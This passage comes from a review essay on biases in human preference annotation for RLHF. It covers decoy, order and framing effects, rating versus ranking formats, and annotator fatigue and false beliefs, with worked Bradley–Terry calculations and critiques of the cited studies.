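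Yet agreement can rise while the answers become less informative. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the information that one choice gives about the gap between two scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the annotator picks A. At β = 1, this is 0.25 when the responses are equally good. When A is three points better, 95% of annotators would pick it, but the value falls to about 0.045, so each choice gives less than a fifth as much information about the size of the gap. Although a recommender should make choosing easy, a developer who does the same for annotators may collect thousands of answers that only confirm that a good response is better than a terrible one.

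The developer shouldn't show only near-ties either, because a habit that annotators share could then determine the result. A mixture of close and clear pairs avoids both problems, and the clear ones also help identify careless annotators.

### From an unhappy shopper to a wrong label

It is tempting to infer from the jam experiment that longer rankings produce worse training data. The inference needs all of the following to be true:

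- More options make people less satisfied. On average they don't, but they can when the options are complex or people are unsure what they want.
- The effect appears with as few as four or nine options. Haynes's experiment gives some support for ten, under time pressure.
- The effect reaches people who have to answer and don't keep what they choose.
- People who find a choice harder or less satisfying choose less accurately or less consistently.

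The third claim is doubtful for paid annotators. *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* describes a field experiment with 1.6 million shoppers, in which the chance of buying a recommended product rose and then fell as the number of recommendations grew. Up to 64% of the fall came from people who never clicked on any product. Paid annotators can't ignore the task this way, but chatbot users can, so asking users to compare more responses could cause selection bias by changing which users reply and which comparisons they skip.

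The last claim has the least direct support, because the meta-analyses cover other outcomes. Scheibehenne and colleagues combined measures of satisfaction, whether people chose at all, how much they consumed and how strongly they preferred their choice. Chernev and colleagues found that satisfaction or confidence, regret, putting off the choice and the likelihood of switching were equally good measures of overload. A developer needs to know whether the annotator picked the more accurate response, and whether she would pick it again. Switching comes closest to the second question, but someone who exchanges a chocolate she chose may just want to try another, so switching doesn't necessarily show the inconsistency of an annotator who reverses her judgement of the same two responses.

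Some indirect evidence about accuracy comes from experiments, cited by Scheibehenne and colleagues, in which people given more information made less informed choices. The experimenters measured information by its entropy, which depends on the number of options but more strongly on how many attributes each option has and how much those attributes vary. If the same holds for annotators, long and complicated responses may reduce accuracy more than an extra response on the screen does.

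Difficulty can also make people more careful. In the film experiment, people with 20 good options searched more and took longer. An annotator ranking two similar responses may notice an error she would have missed if she had compared either one with a much worse response. If she complains that ranking is hard work, the developer can't tell from that whether she ranked badly.

Rankings may be worth using even if they lower accuracy. Suppose an annotator spends nearly all her time reading and gets through 36 responses in an hour. She can judge 18 separate pairs, or rank nine sets of four, which gives 54 pairs. If she judges 73% of the separate pairs correctly and mistakes within a ranking are independent, the 54 pairs are more informative as long as more than about 64% of them are right. (The comparison uses n(p − ½)²/(p(1 − p)), which determines how reliable a majority of n votes is when each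 is right with probability p.) But if all her mistakes come from misreading, each ranking is worth only about two separate pairs, and even a small loss of accuracy would cancel the advantage. So the developer has to measure both the number of mistakes and how they cluster.

Fatigue complicates such measurements. A tired annotator may choose more randomly or rely on a shortcut, such as picking the longer response. Ranking nine responses thirty times takes longer than comparing two responses thirty times, so annotators who rank could do worse late in a session because they have worked longer. Comparing annotators on their first task of the day is cleaner, since the work has not yet tired them.

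To separate the effect of the number of responses from that of the amount of reading, a developer could randomly give some annotators four 100-word responses and others two 200-word responses, so that both groups read 400 words. A third group with two 100-word responses would show the effect of length alone. Every screen could include one response with a planted factual error, so that the developer can count how often annotators prefer it to a correct one. A week later, the developer could show each annotator pairs of responses from their earlier screens and record how often they reverse their judgement.

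## Alternatives, order, wording and answer format

Adding options can make a choice harder, and it can also change which of the original options people prefer, even when hardly anyone wants the new one. If an annotator has a settled preference between two responses, it should stay the same when the other responses on the screen, the order of the two, the wording of the question or the answer format changes. Researchers have found that each of these changes can affect people's answers, though there is much less evidence from AI feedback for some than for others.

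### Other options on the screen

A context effect is a change in the preference between two options caused by the other options presented with them. In the best-known case, the decoy effect, an inferior option makes a similar one look better. Felfernig and colleagues illustrate it with robots. The first costs 3,000 and scores 9 for reliability, and the second costs 1,500 and scores 4.5. A buyer could reasonably pick either. Adding a third robot that costs 5,000 and scores 10 makes the first look like a sensible compromise, because it is nearly as reliable as the third for much less money.

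Felfernig describes two other kinds of decoy. One costs slightly less than the target (the option it helps) but is much worse. The other is both more expensive and worse than the target. The second case is called asymmetric dominance, because the target beats the decoy on both price and quality, while the competitor beats it on only one, such as price. Someone who compares the options in pairs therefore sees a clear win over the decoy for the target, but not for the competitor.

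Teppan and Felfernig studied decoys in recommender systems, using hotel rooms in 2009 and game characters in 2012. Felfernig and colleagues describe a similar study of financial products. In one version, people chose among bonds, gold and funds. Another version added shares as a decoy, because they were much riskier than funds and often returned about the same. Adding shares made people more likely to pick funds. Some people who didn't know how risky funds were may simply have learnt from the longer list that riskier products exist.

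Researchers disagree about how common decoy effects are. Two 2014 papers in the *Journal of Marketing Research* questioned them. Frederick, Lee and Baskin found the effect mainly when people saw each option's qualities as numbers, and mostly failed to find it when people saw pictures or tried the products. Yang and Lynn also had little success reproducing it. Simonson replied that many of these attempts were poor tests, because a decoy can only work on people who notice that the target is better. *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems*, a later study in *Information Systems Research*, cites both sides. It also draws on research into when people follow advice, which is relevant because a recommender can mark an item as recommended while a decoy makes it look better.

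Decoys may affect an annotator comparing chatbot responses less than someone choosing a hotel by price and stars, because the annotator has no table of numbers and must notice for herself that one response is a worse version of another. However, being responsible for a choice may strengthen the effect. Felfernig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people sat together and chose among job applicants, each described by two scores. The decoy had more influence when participants were responsible for the candidate they chose, perhaps because "better than the other one on both scores" is an easy reason to give.

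### Why fixed scores can't fit a decoy effect

Suppose people split 50:50 between responses A and B. The developer then adds D, which resembles A but contains an error, so that A clearly beats it. People now choose A, B and D in the proportions 60:35:5. The Bradley–Terry model has a form for more than two options:

P(A chosen from A, B and D) = exp(βr_A) / (exp(βr_A) + exp(βr_B) + exp(βr_D))

The formula for B has the same denominator, so D's score cancels out when we divide one by the other:

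P(A) / P(B) = exp(β(r_A − r_B))

The 50:50 split means A and B have equal scores. They should then get equal shares whatever D's score is, or 47.5% each if D gets 5%. The 60:35 split requires A to score 0.54 points higher than B (ln(60/35), with β = 1), so no fixed scores can fit both results.

People can also break this rule without any bias. Suppose half of the annotators like terse responses and the other half like chatty ones, so one response of each kind gets 50% of the votes. If the developer adds a second chatty response of the same quality, the two chatty responses get 25% each. The terse response now gets twice as many votes as the original chatty one, although no one's preferences have changed. The formula fails here because it uses one set of scores for all annotators.

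A mixture of tastes can't explain the decoy example, in which adding D raises A's share from 50% to 60%. If every annotator has her own fixed ranking, anyone who picks A out of three responses would also pick it out of two, so adding D can't raise A's share. Economists call this property regularity. D must therefore have changed how some people compared A with B.

Showing only two responses avoids the decoy effect, which requires a third option. The effect can occur when people pick the best of four pictures from an image generator, or rank up to nine responses as they did for InstructGPT. A developer who converted the 60:35 split into pairwise comparisons would record that A beats B 63% of the time, even though people who saw only A and B would split evenly.

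In a large dataset, decoys that help one kind of response might cancel out those that help another. They would not cancel if a model wrote mostly long responses of varying quality and only occasionally a short one, because the best long response would usually appear beside a similar but worse one, and the short response would not. To test for a decoy effect, a developer could show all annotators the same two responses, A and B, adding a worse version of A for half of them and a worse version of B for the rest.

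### Which feature or argument comes first

Many recommenders introduce a product's properties one at a time. Felfernig describes studies of such dialogues in which people recalled the properties at the beginning and end more often than those in the middle, and also tended to use them as criteria when choosing a product. This serial-position effect occurred even when the first and last properties were unfamiliar. A system that asks about a camera's weight first may therefore make the customer more likely to choose a camera by its weight.

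Memory matters less when an annotator can look back at both responses. But she probably can't keep twenty pages of guidelines in mind, so she might give extra weight to the criteria she read first or last, even if the developer meant the order to be arbitrary.

The order of arguments in a review can also change a rating. Felfernig and colleagues report an experiment in which people in groups of five or six evaluated restaurants using Choicla, the group-decision program described earlier. The researchers put either the positive or the negative arguments at the beginning and end of a review. People who gave star ratings scored the restaurants significantly lower when the negative arguments came first and last. People who rated ambience, price, quality and location separately showed no significant difference between the two orders.

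Felfernig and colleagues infer that rating each aspect separately can counteract the bias. This is plausible, since someone who has to score a restaurant's location must look for that information wherever it appears in the review. But finding a significant order effect with one format and not the other does not show that the formats differ. Order could have had a similar effect on both, with noisier data hiding it in one. The researchers would need to compare the two effects directly.

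### The response on the left

People tend to inspect the top of a list of links, but Felfernig and colleagues also cite a study of job interviews in which later candidates were more likely to be chosen. We therefore can't predict from the recommender studies which of two AI responses will benefit from its position. An annotator in a hurry might pick the left-hand response as soon as it looks good enough, while one who reads both in full might remember the second better.

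The studies considered here offer little direct evidence on human annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues proposed a test of order effects but did not run it. In the study of response similarity described earlier, annotators gave almost the same ratings after the researchers reversed the order of the responses. But similarity is symmetric, so a preference for the response on the left would have had little effect on the ratings.

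Language models that replace annotators can also favor the first option. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course on applying survey research to training data, lists this among the biases that language models share with people. Developers can check an LLM judge for it by presenting each pair in both orders, without including the earlier verdict in the prompt. People may remember their first answer, so it is better to show each order to different people.

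Randomising the order stops a habit of favouring the left-hand response from always helping the same response, but the habit still distorts the estimated gap. The annotators in the earlier example favour the left-hand response as if it were 1.5 points better. If A is again truly one point better than B, they pick A 92% of the time when it is on the left and 38% of the time when it is on the right. The average is 65%, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a gap of 0.62 points instead of 1. A still ranks first, but by too small a margin.

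A developer who recorded the positions can recover both numbers by converting each percentage to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds are 2.5 when A is on the left and −0.5 when it is on the right. Their average is the true gap of 1 point, and half the difference between them is the left-hand advantage of 1.5.

Detecting a weaker habit takes a lot of data. If annotators picked the left-hand response 53% of the time, a developer would need about 2,200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split. The overall percentage can also hide the problem, because a panel in which half the people favour the left and half favour the right equally strongly would average 50%. Checking each annotator separately would reveal this, provided each has judged enough pairs.

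The same kind of cancellation can occur between tasks. Beck and colleagues (2024), cited by Eckman and colleagues, found that the order of items affected annotators' labels. Survey researchers distinguish assimilation, where a judgement moves towards the previous item, from contrast, where it moves away. If some annotators assimilate and others contrast, the average effect of the previous item may be near zero even though it changed many labels.

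### Wording that leaves the facts the same

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by wording that leaves the facts the same. In one of Felfernig's examples, people prefer meat described as "80% lean" to meat described as "20% fat". In another, two companies sell wood pellets. One charges €24.50 per 100 kg and gives a €2.50 discount for cash. The other charges €22.00 and adds €2.50 for paying by credit card. Both companies therefore charge €22.00 in cash and €24.50 by card, yet buyers tend to prefer the first. One explanation comes from prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. It holds that people give more weight to a loss than to an equal gain, so paying a surcharge feels worse than missing a discount.

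Some changes of wording, however, give annotators relevant information. PluriHarms includes two versions of a request asking which household items people use to injure themselves. In one, the writer explains that they want to understand the risks in order to avoid them. People gave that version an average harm rating of 63, compared with 68 for the version without the explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues expected a difference in this direction because the explanation suggests a protective purpose.

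Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of requests whose wordings they considered equivalent. Participants rated how harmful each request was on a scale from 1 to 100. The average shift between wordings was 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the shift was statistically significant for one pair (p = 0.025). About 13% of participants, which would be two people, changed at least one rating by 15 points or more.

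These figures are hard to reconcile. If the standard deviation of 11.5 points describes the variation between the two pairs, it implies shifts of about 26 and 10 points. But the average shift would have been only about 25 points even if the two people with large changes had moved across the whole scale and the other 13 had each moved 14 points in the same direction. At least one of the published numbers must be wrong or measure something other than it appears to.

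Rewording had a more modest effect in the larger dataset, PluriHarms. It noticeably changed the average rating for the reactor requests but hardly changed it for the software vulnerability requests, which the survey reused. The third equivalent pair, about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, averaged 6.2 with both wordings. The survey is suggestive evidence that wording can shift harm ratings, but 15 people and two pairs are too few to establish how often this happens.

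It also tells developers little about the wording of the question, because the harm ratings tested changes to the requests people judged rather than to the question they answered. Participants also rated 15 chatbot responses in the style of PRISM, and the printed example from that task changes the question from how much they "like" an answer to how much they "prefer" it. "Prefer" is an odd word for a single response, since readers have to imagine the alternative. The published results cover only the harm ratings.

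### When annotation is treated as a survey

How a developer collects labels can change them, even when the items stay the same. Eckman and colleagues present an experiment with five designs for collecting labels on offensive language and hate speech. Depending on the design, annotators called 52% to 59% of items offensive and 27% to 34% hate speech. Models trained on the labels differed less, with a balanced accuracy of 77% to 80% for offensive language and 68% to 70% for hate speech. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to items with and without the label. Models trained on labels from one design did worse on offensive language, and those from another did worse on hate speech. Order effects may be the reason, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

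D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is a hybrid of survey research and content moderation. Developers elicit, filter and combine people's judgements, as in a survey, and the result directly determines which outputs a model produces or suppresses, as in moderation. The paper focuses on how developers select and instruct raters, drawing on OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards. It finds that, by the standards of survey research, developers do not adequately establish that their questions measure what they are supposed to, define whose views the answers represent, or justify how they combine and interpret the answers.

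A survey researcher tries not to tell people what to answer, whereas a moderator's rules are supposed to determine the answer. If a developer's guidelines define a good medical response as one that recommends seeing a doctor, annotators will favour such responses, as the developer intended. It would be a mistake to present their choices as evidence that people like being sent to a doctor. Disagreement in a survey may reflect a real difference of opinion, but a moderator may reasonably treat it as a failure to apply the rule.

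This makes framing effects in guidelines harder to define. Annotators' answers should change when the policy changes, but not when the same policy is reworded. A developer could give two wordings of one rule to randomly chosen groups of annotators and compare their judgements of the same responses. If the judgements differed, at least one group would be reading the rule in a way the developer did not expect.

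D'Alonzo and colleagues' analysis can show that public documents leave out information readers need. They object that raters receive an interpretation of "good" in advance and that disagreements then disappear from the data. But reading company documents can't measure how much a particular instruction changed raters' answers. The five-design experiment comes closer, although it studied labels for offensive language, not comparisons of chatbot responses.

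"Which response is more honest and helpful?" is a double-barrelled question because it asks about two qualities but accepts one answer. If response A is more honest and response B is more helpful, two annotators can agree about both qualities and still choose different responses. Eckman and colleagues list avoiding double-barrelled questions among the tested principles of survey research. Asking about honesty and helpfulness separately would show that the annotators agree, though the developer would still have to decide how to weigh the two.

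Asking people to explain their answers may weaken some biases and strengthen others. Felfernig and colleagues cite evidence that framing effects weaken when people must explain a final decision, but in the experiment on job applicants, responsibility for a decision strengthened the decoy effect. An annotator who has to write a justification may think harder about what a question means, but may also look for the response that is easiest to defend.

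### Rating, ordering and ticking boxes

People can answer the same question differently depending on the answer format. Preference reversals between gambles, described earlier, are the classic example. Recommender researchers have compared more everyday formats, usually to see which produces better recommendations.

Pommeranz and colleagues (2012), who listed possible biases in elicitation without measuring them, wanted to design better interfaces. According to Rieger and colleagues, they compared several ways of entering preferences:

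- rating items on a nine-point scale from like to dislike;
- putting items in order;
- expressing a feeling about each item;
- changing the preference for one item at a time and immediately seeing the effect.

The study then compared the ranked list the system derived from each person's answers with a list that person had made. Participants most liked the less demanding rating tasks, which also produced the lists that best matched their own. They also found it very useful to explore how their interests and preferences led to the recommendations.

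This is good evidence that an easy-to-use format can capture what people say they want. The format could still be biased, though, because the person's own list is also a stated preference. If the same anchor influenced both lists, they could match perfectly and be equally distorted.

In *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?*, Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi (2020) checked people's answers against their later choices. They began by asking 23 people at a software company why they had picked certain articles and images. Participants mentioned their hobbies and plans, qualities of the item, other people, and feelings that were hard to put into words. The researchers used some of these reasons to write TellY (short for "Tell Why"), a questionnaire with four tick-box questions about qualities, activities, inspirations and current goals.

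They then recruited 518 people online and randomly gave each person one of four formats. Some filled in TellY, some ticked categories such as "Science and Tech", some rated 12 items as interesting or not, and some took a ten-item personality test. Everyone then bookmarked at least three of 12 articles and at least three of 12 images. They trained a program to predict these bookmarks from the earlier answers. In the table, effort and perceived informativeness are rated from 1 to 7, and higher F1 scores mean better predictions.

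| Format | Median time | Reported effort | Perceived informativeness | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality test | 29 seconds | 2.30 | 3.29 | 0.26 |
| Categories | 16 seconds | 2.27 | 4.64 | 0.30 |
| Item ratings | 55 seconds | 2.53 | 4.51 | 0.30 |
| TellY | 38 seconds | 2.26 | 3.92 | 0.34 |

TellY predicted people's choices better than categories or item ratings did, even though people thought those two gave the most information about their tastes. Ticking categories predicted choices as well as rating items did and took less than a third of the time. Asking annotators which format best expresses their preferences is therefore a poor way to choose one.

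TellY had an advantage, however, because Schnabel and colleagues wrote its answer options from the reasons people gave for choosing among the same 12 articles and a similar set of images. The questionnaire might predict less well for other items. The precision of the F1 scores is also easy to overestimate. The researchers repeated the calculation 25 times with different splits of the data, but this doesn't measure how much the scores would change with a new sample of people.

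The predictions were also poor in absolute terms. People bookmarked about 36% of the items, so a program predicting that everyone would bookmark everything would find all the bookmarks and be right 36% of the time. Calculated the usual way, its F1 score would be about 0.5 (2 × 0.36 × 1/(0.36 + 1)), higher than TellY's. The experiment shows which format led to better predictions from the same kinds of algorithm, but a service would need much more information to make useful recommendations.

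### When ratings and rankings conflict

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) offers the most direct comparison of formats for AI responses. Annotators rated responses individually and also ranked them against each other. The paper converted the ratings into preferences by counting the higher-scored response as the winner and equal scores as a tie. The ratings and rankings conflicted in about 60% of the feedback data. Of 500 comparisons by people, 30.9% were ties under ranking and 40.8% were ties under rating.

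Ratings and comparisons can conflict even when an annotator's preference stays the same, because rating scales are coarse. An annotator who thinks one response deserves 4.4 on a five-point scale and another deserves 3.6 has to give both a 4, though she would pick the first if asked to compare them.

If the 60% disagreement rate applies to the human comparisons, the published percentages limit how many pairs could be complete reversals. Let E be the percentage of pairs tied in both formats. The two tie rates add up to 71.7%, which counts these shared ties twice, so (71.7 − 2E)% of pairs were tied in exactly one format. Complete reversals make up the rest of the 60%, or (2E − 11.7)% of pairs. Both formats picked the same winner in the remaining (40 − E)%.

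*Peering Through Preferences* also reports that when the ratings picked a winner, the rankings agreed more often than they conflicted. If E is the percentage of pairs tied in both formats, then 40 − E is the percentage with the same winner in both, and 2E − 11.7 is the percentage with opposite winners. The first must be larger than the second, so E is below about 17% and complete reversals are below about 23%. The formats disagreed on 60% of pairs, so at least 37% of pairs had a winner in one format and a tie in the other. Most of the disagreements were therefore about whether there was a difference worth reporting.

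Even so, the overall agreement is low. The two formats agree 40% of the time, only slightly more than the 33% expected if they were unrelated, had the published tie rates, and A and B were equally likely to win. The researchers also collected written explanations and concluded that people judged the responses differently in the two formats. That could be right, but the choice-blindness experiment gives some reason to be cautious about using people's explanations to infer why they chose a response.

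Some of the conflict may have little to do with the format, because people change their minds even when the format stays the same. They did so in 32% of the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. That study used different responses and different people, so subtracting 32% from 60% would not give the size of the format effect. To measure it, researchers would need to know how often people contradict their own ratings when they rate the same material again, and how often they contradict their own comparisons when they repeat those.

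### Are comparisons more reliable?

Comparisons have an advantage over ratings when two responses differ slightly. An annotator can pick the better one without deciding whether either deserves a 4 or a 5, and annotators don't need to use a scale in the same way. This may explain why people reported fewer ties when ranking than when rating. But fewer ties do not prove that the extra preferences were real, because guessing would also reduce ties.

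Dropping the tie option may also raise agreement between raters without improving their judgements, because raters agree by chance more often when they have fewer options. Two people who choose at random between two responses agree 50% of the time, while two who choose at random among A, B and a tie agree only 33% of the time. An agreement rate of 60% is therefore a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement without the tie option, and two-fifths of the way with it.

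Each format also hides a different kind of inconsistency. Ratings and rankings can never contain a cycle, in which an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Separate comparisons can, but only if the developer asks her about every pair in the cycle. Many developers collect only one comparison per prompt, so her preferences about that prompt look consistent even when they are cyclic.

Comparisons may also give repeatable results without measuring what a chatbot's user would like. In a 1996 experiment, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new; the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the intact one offered more, but people who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. The number of entries was hard to judge without another dictionary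 for comparison, whereas a torn cover was obviously a defect.

An annotator who sees two responses side by side may likewise notice that one lists eight options and the other five. A user who gets only one response would not make that comparison. The comparison sometimes helps by revealing that one response left out an important warning, but it may also make the annotator care about a difference in length or formatting that no user would mind. Rating each response separately is closer to how people normally use a chatbot, even if annotators find it harder to do consistently.

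Some researchers change the question so that people's answers fit the preference model the learning algorithm assumes, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) did in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Answers that fit the model better are not necessarily closer to what users want, and the same is true of answers that stay the same when a comparison is repeated.

The published conflict rate doesn't show whether comparisons are better than ratings or only hide the inconsistency. A fair test would have the same people rate and compare the same responses, then do both again some weeks later, with ties allowed in both formats. In some pairs, one response would contain a planted factual error. If repeated ratings conflicted with each other as often as ratings conflicted with comparisons, the format would not be the main problem. If comparisons were more repeatable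 and also caught more of the errors, developers would have good reason to prefer them. If comparisons were more repeatable but caught fewer errors, annotators would be consistently missing something they had checked when rating each response separately.

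## Whether findings about recommender users hold for people who label AI outputs

Most of the experiments described so far asked people about films, jokes, hotels or backpacks. A developer who relies on them is assuming that annotators, who do a different job for different reasons, would behave in the same way. That argument has three premises:

- The effect is real among recommender users.
- The labelling task contains the feature that triggers it.
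- Annotators respond to that feature as recommender users do.

The argument that anchoring affects annotators has three steps: a displayed prediction moves people's ratings, some annotators see labels suggested by a model, and their own labels will therefore move towards the suggestions. Modest doubts about each step add up. If each were 80% likely, independently of the others, there would be only a 51% chance that all three hold.

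### Three objections and the replies

Some famous effects have shrunk or vanished when other researchers looked for them. Choice overload averages about zero across experiments, and several attempts to reproduce the decoy effect failed. Redesigning a screen to prevent either might solve a problem that doesn't exist. But each effect should be considered separately, because others have appeared in more than one setting. Researchers found anchoring on displayed ratings both on a working film site and in laboratory experiments with randomly assigned numbers. Random votes also changed scores on two public websites.

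An ordinary comparison screen lacks the triggers for several of these effects, such as predicted scores, votes and a third option, but triggers may appear elsewhere in an annotator's job, which also includes guidelines, calibration sessions and sometimes labels that a model filled in. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (2023), Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues warned that guidelines, tutorials and examples might strongly anchor the labels that follow. They did not measure this, and they also reported that guidelines generally seem to improve the data. A developer can check for triggers without running an experiment by going through everything an annotator sees, from the first training page onwards.

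The premise that annotators respond as recommender users do is the hardest to defend, because annotators have instructions, practice and the text in front of them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotations are a reasonable measure of preferences if annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, already hold stable views, and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. They think many comparisons meet these conditions. A viewer torn between 3 and 3.5 stars may follow a displayed number, but an annotator comparing a correct sum with a wrong one has little reason to.

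Knowledge and effort don't reliably protect people from these biases. In the backpack experiment, people who said they knew the products well were influenced about as much as everyone else. People also can't easily guard against an influence they don't notice. Wu recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

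Many participants in recommender experiments were students or people recruited online, doing a task that a researcher had set and choosing products they would never own. In those respects they resemble crowdworkers more than ordinary shoppers.

This makes it plausible that annotators' answers shift in the same direction as recommender users' answers, but it gives no reason to expect a shift of the same size. Anchoring moved ratings by roughly 0.2 to 0.35 stars per star of distortion, which can't be converted into a probability that an annotator picks one response over another. For suggested labels, the experiment with 410 crowdworkers tested annotators directly, so a developer can use that result instead of extrapolating from film ratings.

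### A film viewer, a paid annotator and a chatbot user

Preference data can come from someone rating a film they saw last night, a contractor comparing two answers to a tax question, or a chatbot user pressing thumbs up after getting a spreadsheet formula.

| | Film viewer | Paid annotator | Chatbot user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose preference the answer should express | Her own | That of users, as the guidelines describe it | His own |
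| Experience of the item | Has watched all of it | Has read both responses but won't use either | Has read the response but may not have tried it |
| Expertise | Knows best whether she enjoyed it | May know less about tax than the person who asked | Knows his spreadsheet but perhaps not the formula |
| Incentive | Better recommendations | Pay and further work | Almost none |
| Time | As long as she likes | Limited by pay or deadlines | A second or two |
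| Correct answer | None | Often, though not for a poem | Often, though he may not know it |

A film viewer can misremember a film or misuse the rating scale, but nobody can say better than she can whether she liked it. Someone who labels AI outputs has to judge on behalf of other people, so she can report her own preference sincerely and still give the developer the wrong answer. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that pooling crowdworkers' judgements raises the question of whose values a model encodes. That question doesn't arise when a recommender system uses a viewer's ratings to choose films for her.

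In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early RLHF paper, freelance workers agreed with the researchers on 38% of comparisons in a sentiment task and 46% in a summary task, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. Lambert and colleagues report that people in that project chose from four outputs, so random choices would have matched 25% of the time. The workers may have misunderstood what the researchers wanted, but the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time on a small subset, so they were not very sure what they wanted either.

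The raters also differ in how fully they have experienced what they are judging. The viewer has already experienced the item in full. The annotator can reread the text, but she has to imagine how useful the tax advice would be to someone filing a return. The chatbot user will eventually find out whether his formula works, but he may rate the answer before trying it, in which case his thumbs-up reflects how convincing the explanation sounded.

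A chatbot user who doesn't care about a rating can skip it, but an annotator has to answer to get paid. Kaufmann and colleagues describe "straightlining", a habit well known to survey researchers, of selecting the same option whatever the question. Paying more may not solve this. In the labelling research they cite, several studies found no gain in quality from performance bonuses, and some found that higher wages increased the amount of work people did but not its quality.

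The wording of the request differs too. People use a thumbs-up button to approve a single response, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that asking for approval may encourage acquiescence, the tendency to agree. When people compare two responses, they have no statement to agree with.

Film viewers and chatbot users are the most alike, because both volunteer their own opinion of one item at a time, without guidelines. Findings about film ratings should therefore apply better to thumbs-up data than to professional annotation, at least for requests that are mainly about taste. For factual requests, chatbot users are more like annotators, because both can approve a fluent answer that is false.

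The viewer and the annotator have the least in common, except when a viewer rates dozens of films in a row and so makes a long series of judgements, as an annotator does. Findings about tiredness or the influence of the previous item are therefore more relevant to annotators than to someone who rates one chatbot answer a week.

In RLHF, the items people judge also change over time. Kaufmann and colleagues treat training a reward model as a special case of preference elicitation, but point out that the items in RLHF usually come from the model in training and that developers choose which ones people judge. A film stays the same as it collects ratings, but as a chatbot improves, annotators may see fewer terrible responses and more close calls. If annotators favour the left-hand response by half a point, this hardly matters when the right-hand response is three points better, but it makes them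 usually pick the worse one when the gap is only 0.3 points. So a developer who found a bias harmless on an early model's outputs should test for it again on a later model's.

### Tired or distressed annotators

When Kaufmann and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no study that had measured how fatigue or response biases affect RLHF. They relied largely on survey research, including a study in which people's answers changed severely towards the end. Researchers have since measured some influences on annotators, including suggested labels. Annotators plainly get tired, as survey respondents do. If they all judge the tasks in the same order, they will always be tired when they reach the last ones.

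Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that distress could also change annotators' preferences. They use "rater state" for an annotator's current emotions, attention and capacity to regulate them, as opposed to lasting traits such as political views. They hypothesize that annotators under sustained strain prefer responses that acknowledge the user's feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally and delay practical advice.

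The strain could come from the comparisons themselves, if many of them concern abuse or suicide, or from other work for the same vendor, such as labelling violent material. Annotators at one vendor may share schedules, pay and content, so their preferences might shift together instead of cancelling out, whereas film viewers' bad moods don't usually coincide.

The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data on annotators' states or preferences. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence about people who rank responses is limited. Their numbers are illustrative. In one example, if 20% of labels came from annotators in an altered state who were 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of response, an even split would become 53 to 47.

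The pilot study that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose wouldn't show that distress affects labels either. It would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model. Some prompts concern trauma or loneliness, some are neutral, and some fall between a request for support and a request the model should refuse. The pilot would test whether comforting language increases after preference training, especially in answers to distressed users. But GPT-4o, not a human annotator, supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons in that training. The researchers present the pilot as a test of their measurements and say that it can't establish what caused any pattern.

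Their most direct prediction is that annotators increasingly favour responses that validate the user as they spend longer with disturbing content. Testing this requires records that developers keep private. Even those records could be misleading, because annotators with long exposure may also receive different tasks. A developer who needs labels for both distressing and ordinary comparisons could randomize which kind each annotator sees first, then check whether the order affects answers to the ordinary ones. If it didn't, that would be evidence against a short-term effect, although strain that builds up over months could still matter.

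### Preferring the right thing given a false belief

An annotator can also give misleading feedback because she has the facts wrong. Suppose she believes, wrongly, that antibiotics cure colds. She wants the user to get well, so she prefers the response that recommends antibiotics. A reward model trained on her choice cannot separate her good intention from her false belief, and may learn to score the bad advice higher.

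*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) showed that a standard learning method could not recover the right rewards from simulated users who misunderstood what their actions would do. Modelling the misunderstanding before learning the rewards fixed this. Because the users were simulated, the study left open how much beliefs affect real people's feedback.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied beliefs about what an AI system can do. Participants compared pairs of simulated driving videos, one faster and one more cautious, both showing legal driving. Beforehand, some watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw neither. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015).

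The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the person who saw the crash was more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person was. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

The result is less secure than the p-value suggests. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and Dandekar and colleagues randomly dropped eight of those to leave equal groups of 46. They analysed only the answers in which people reported extremely high confidence. Seeing a crash could make people more confident about cautious choices, so this filter might exaggerate the difference between the groups.

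Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, instead varied what people believed about the surroundings. They asked 211 people, nearly all from Arizona State University, to help an elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid with holes in it. They randomly assigned participants to read either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. The goal was always the same, and participants never saw the elf walk, so they couldn't check what they had read about the ground.

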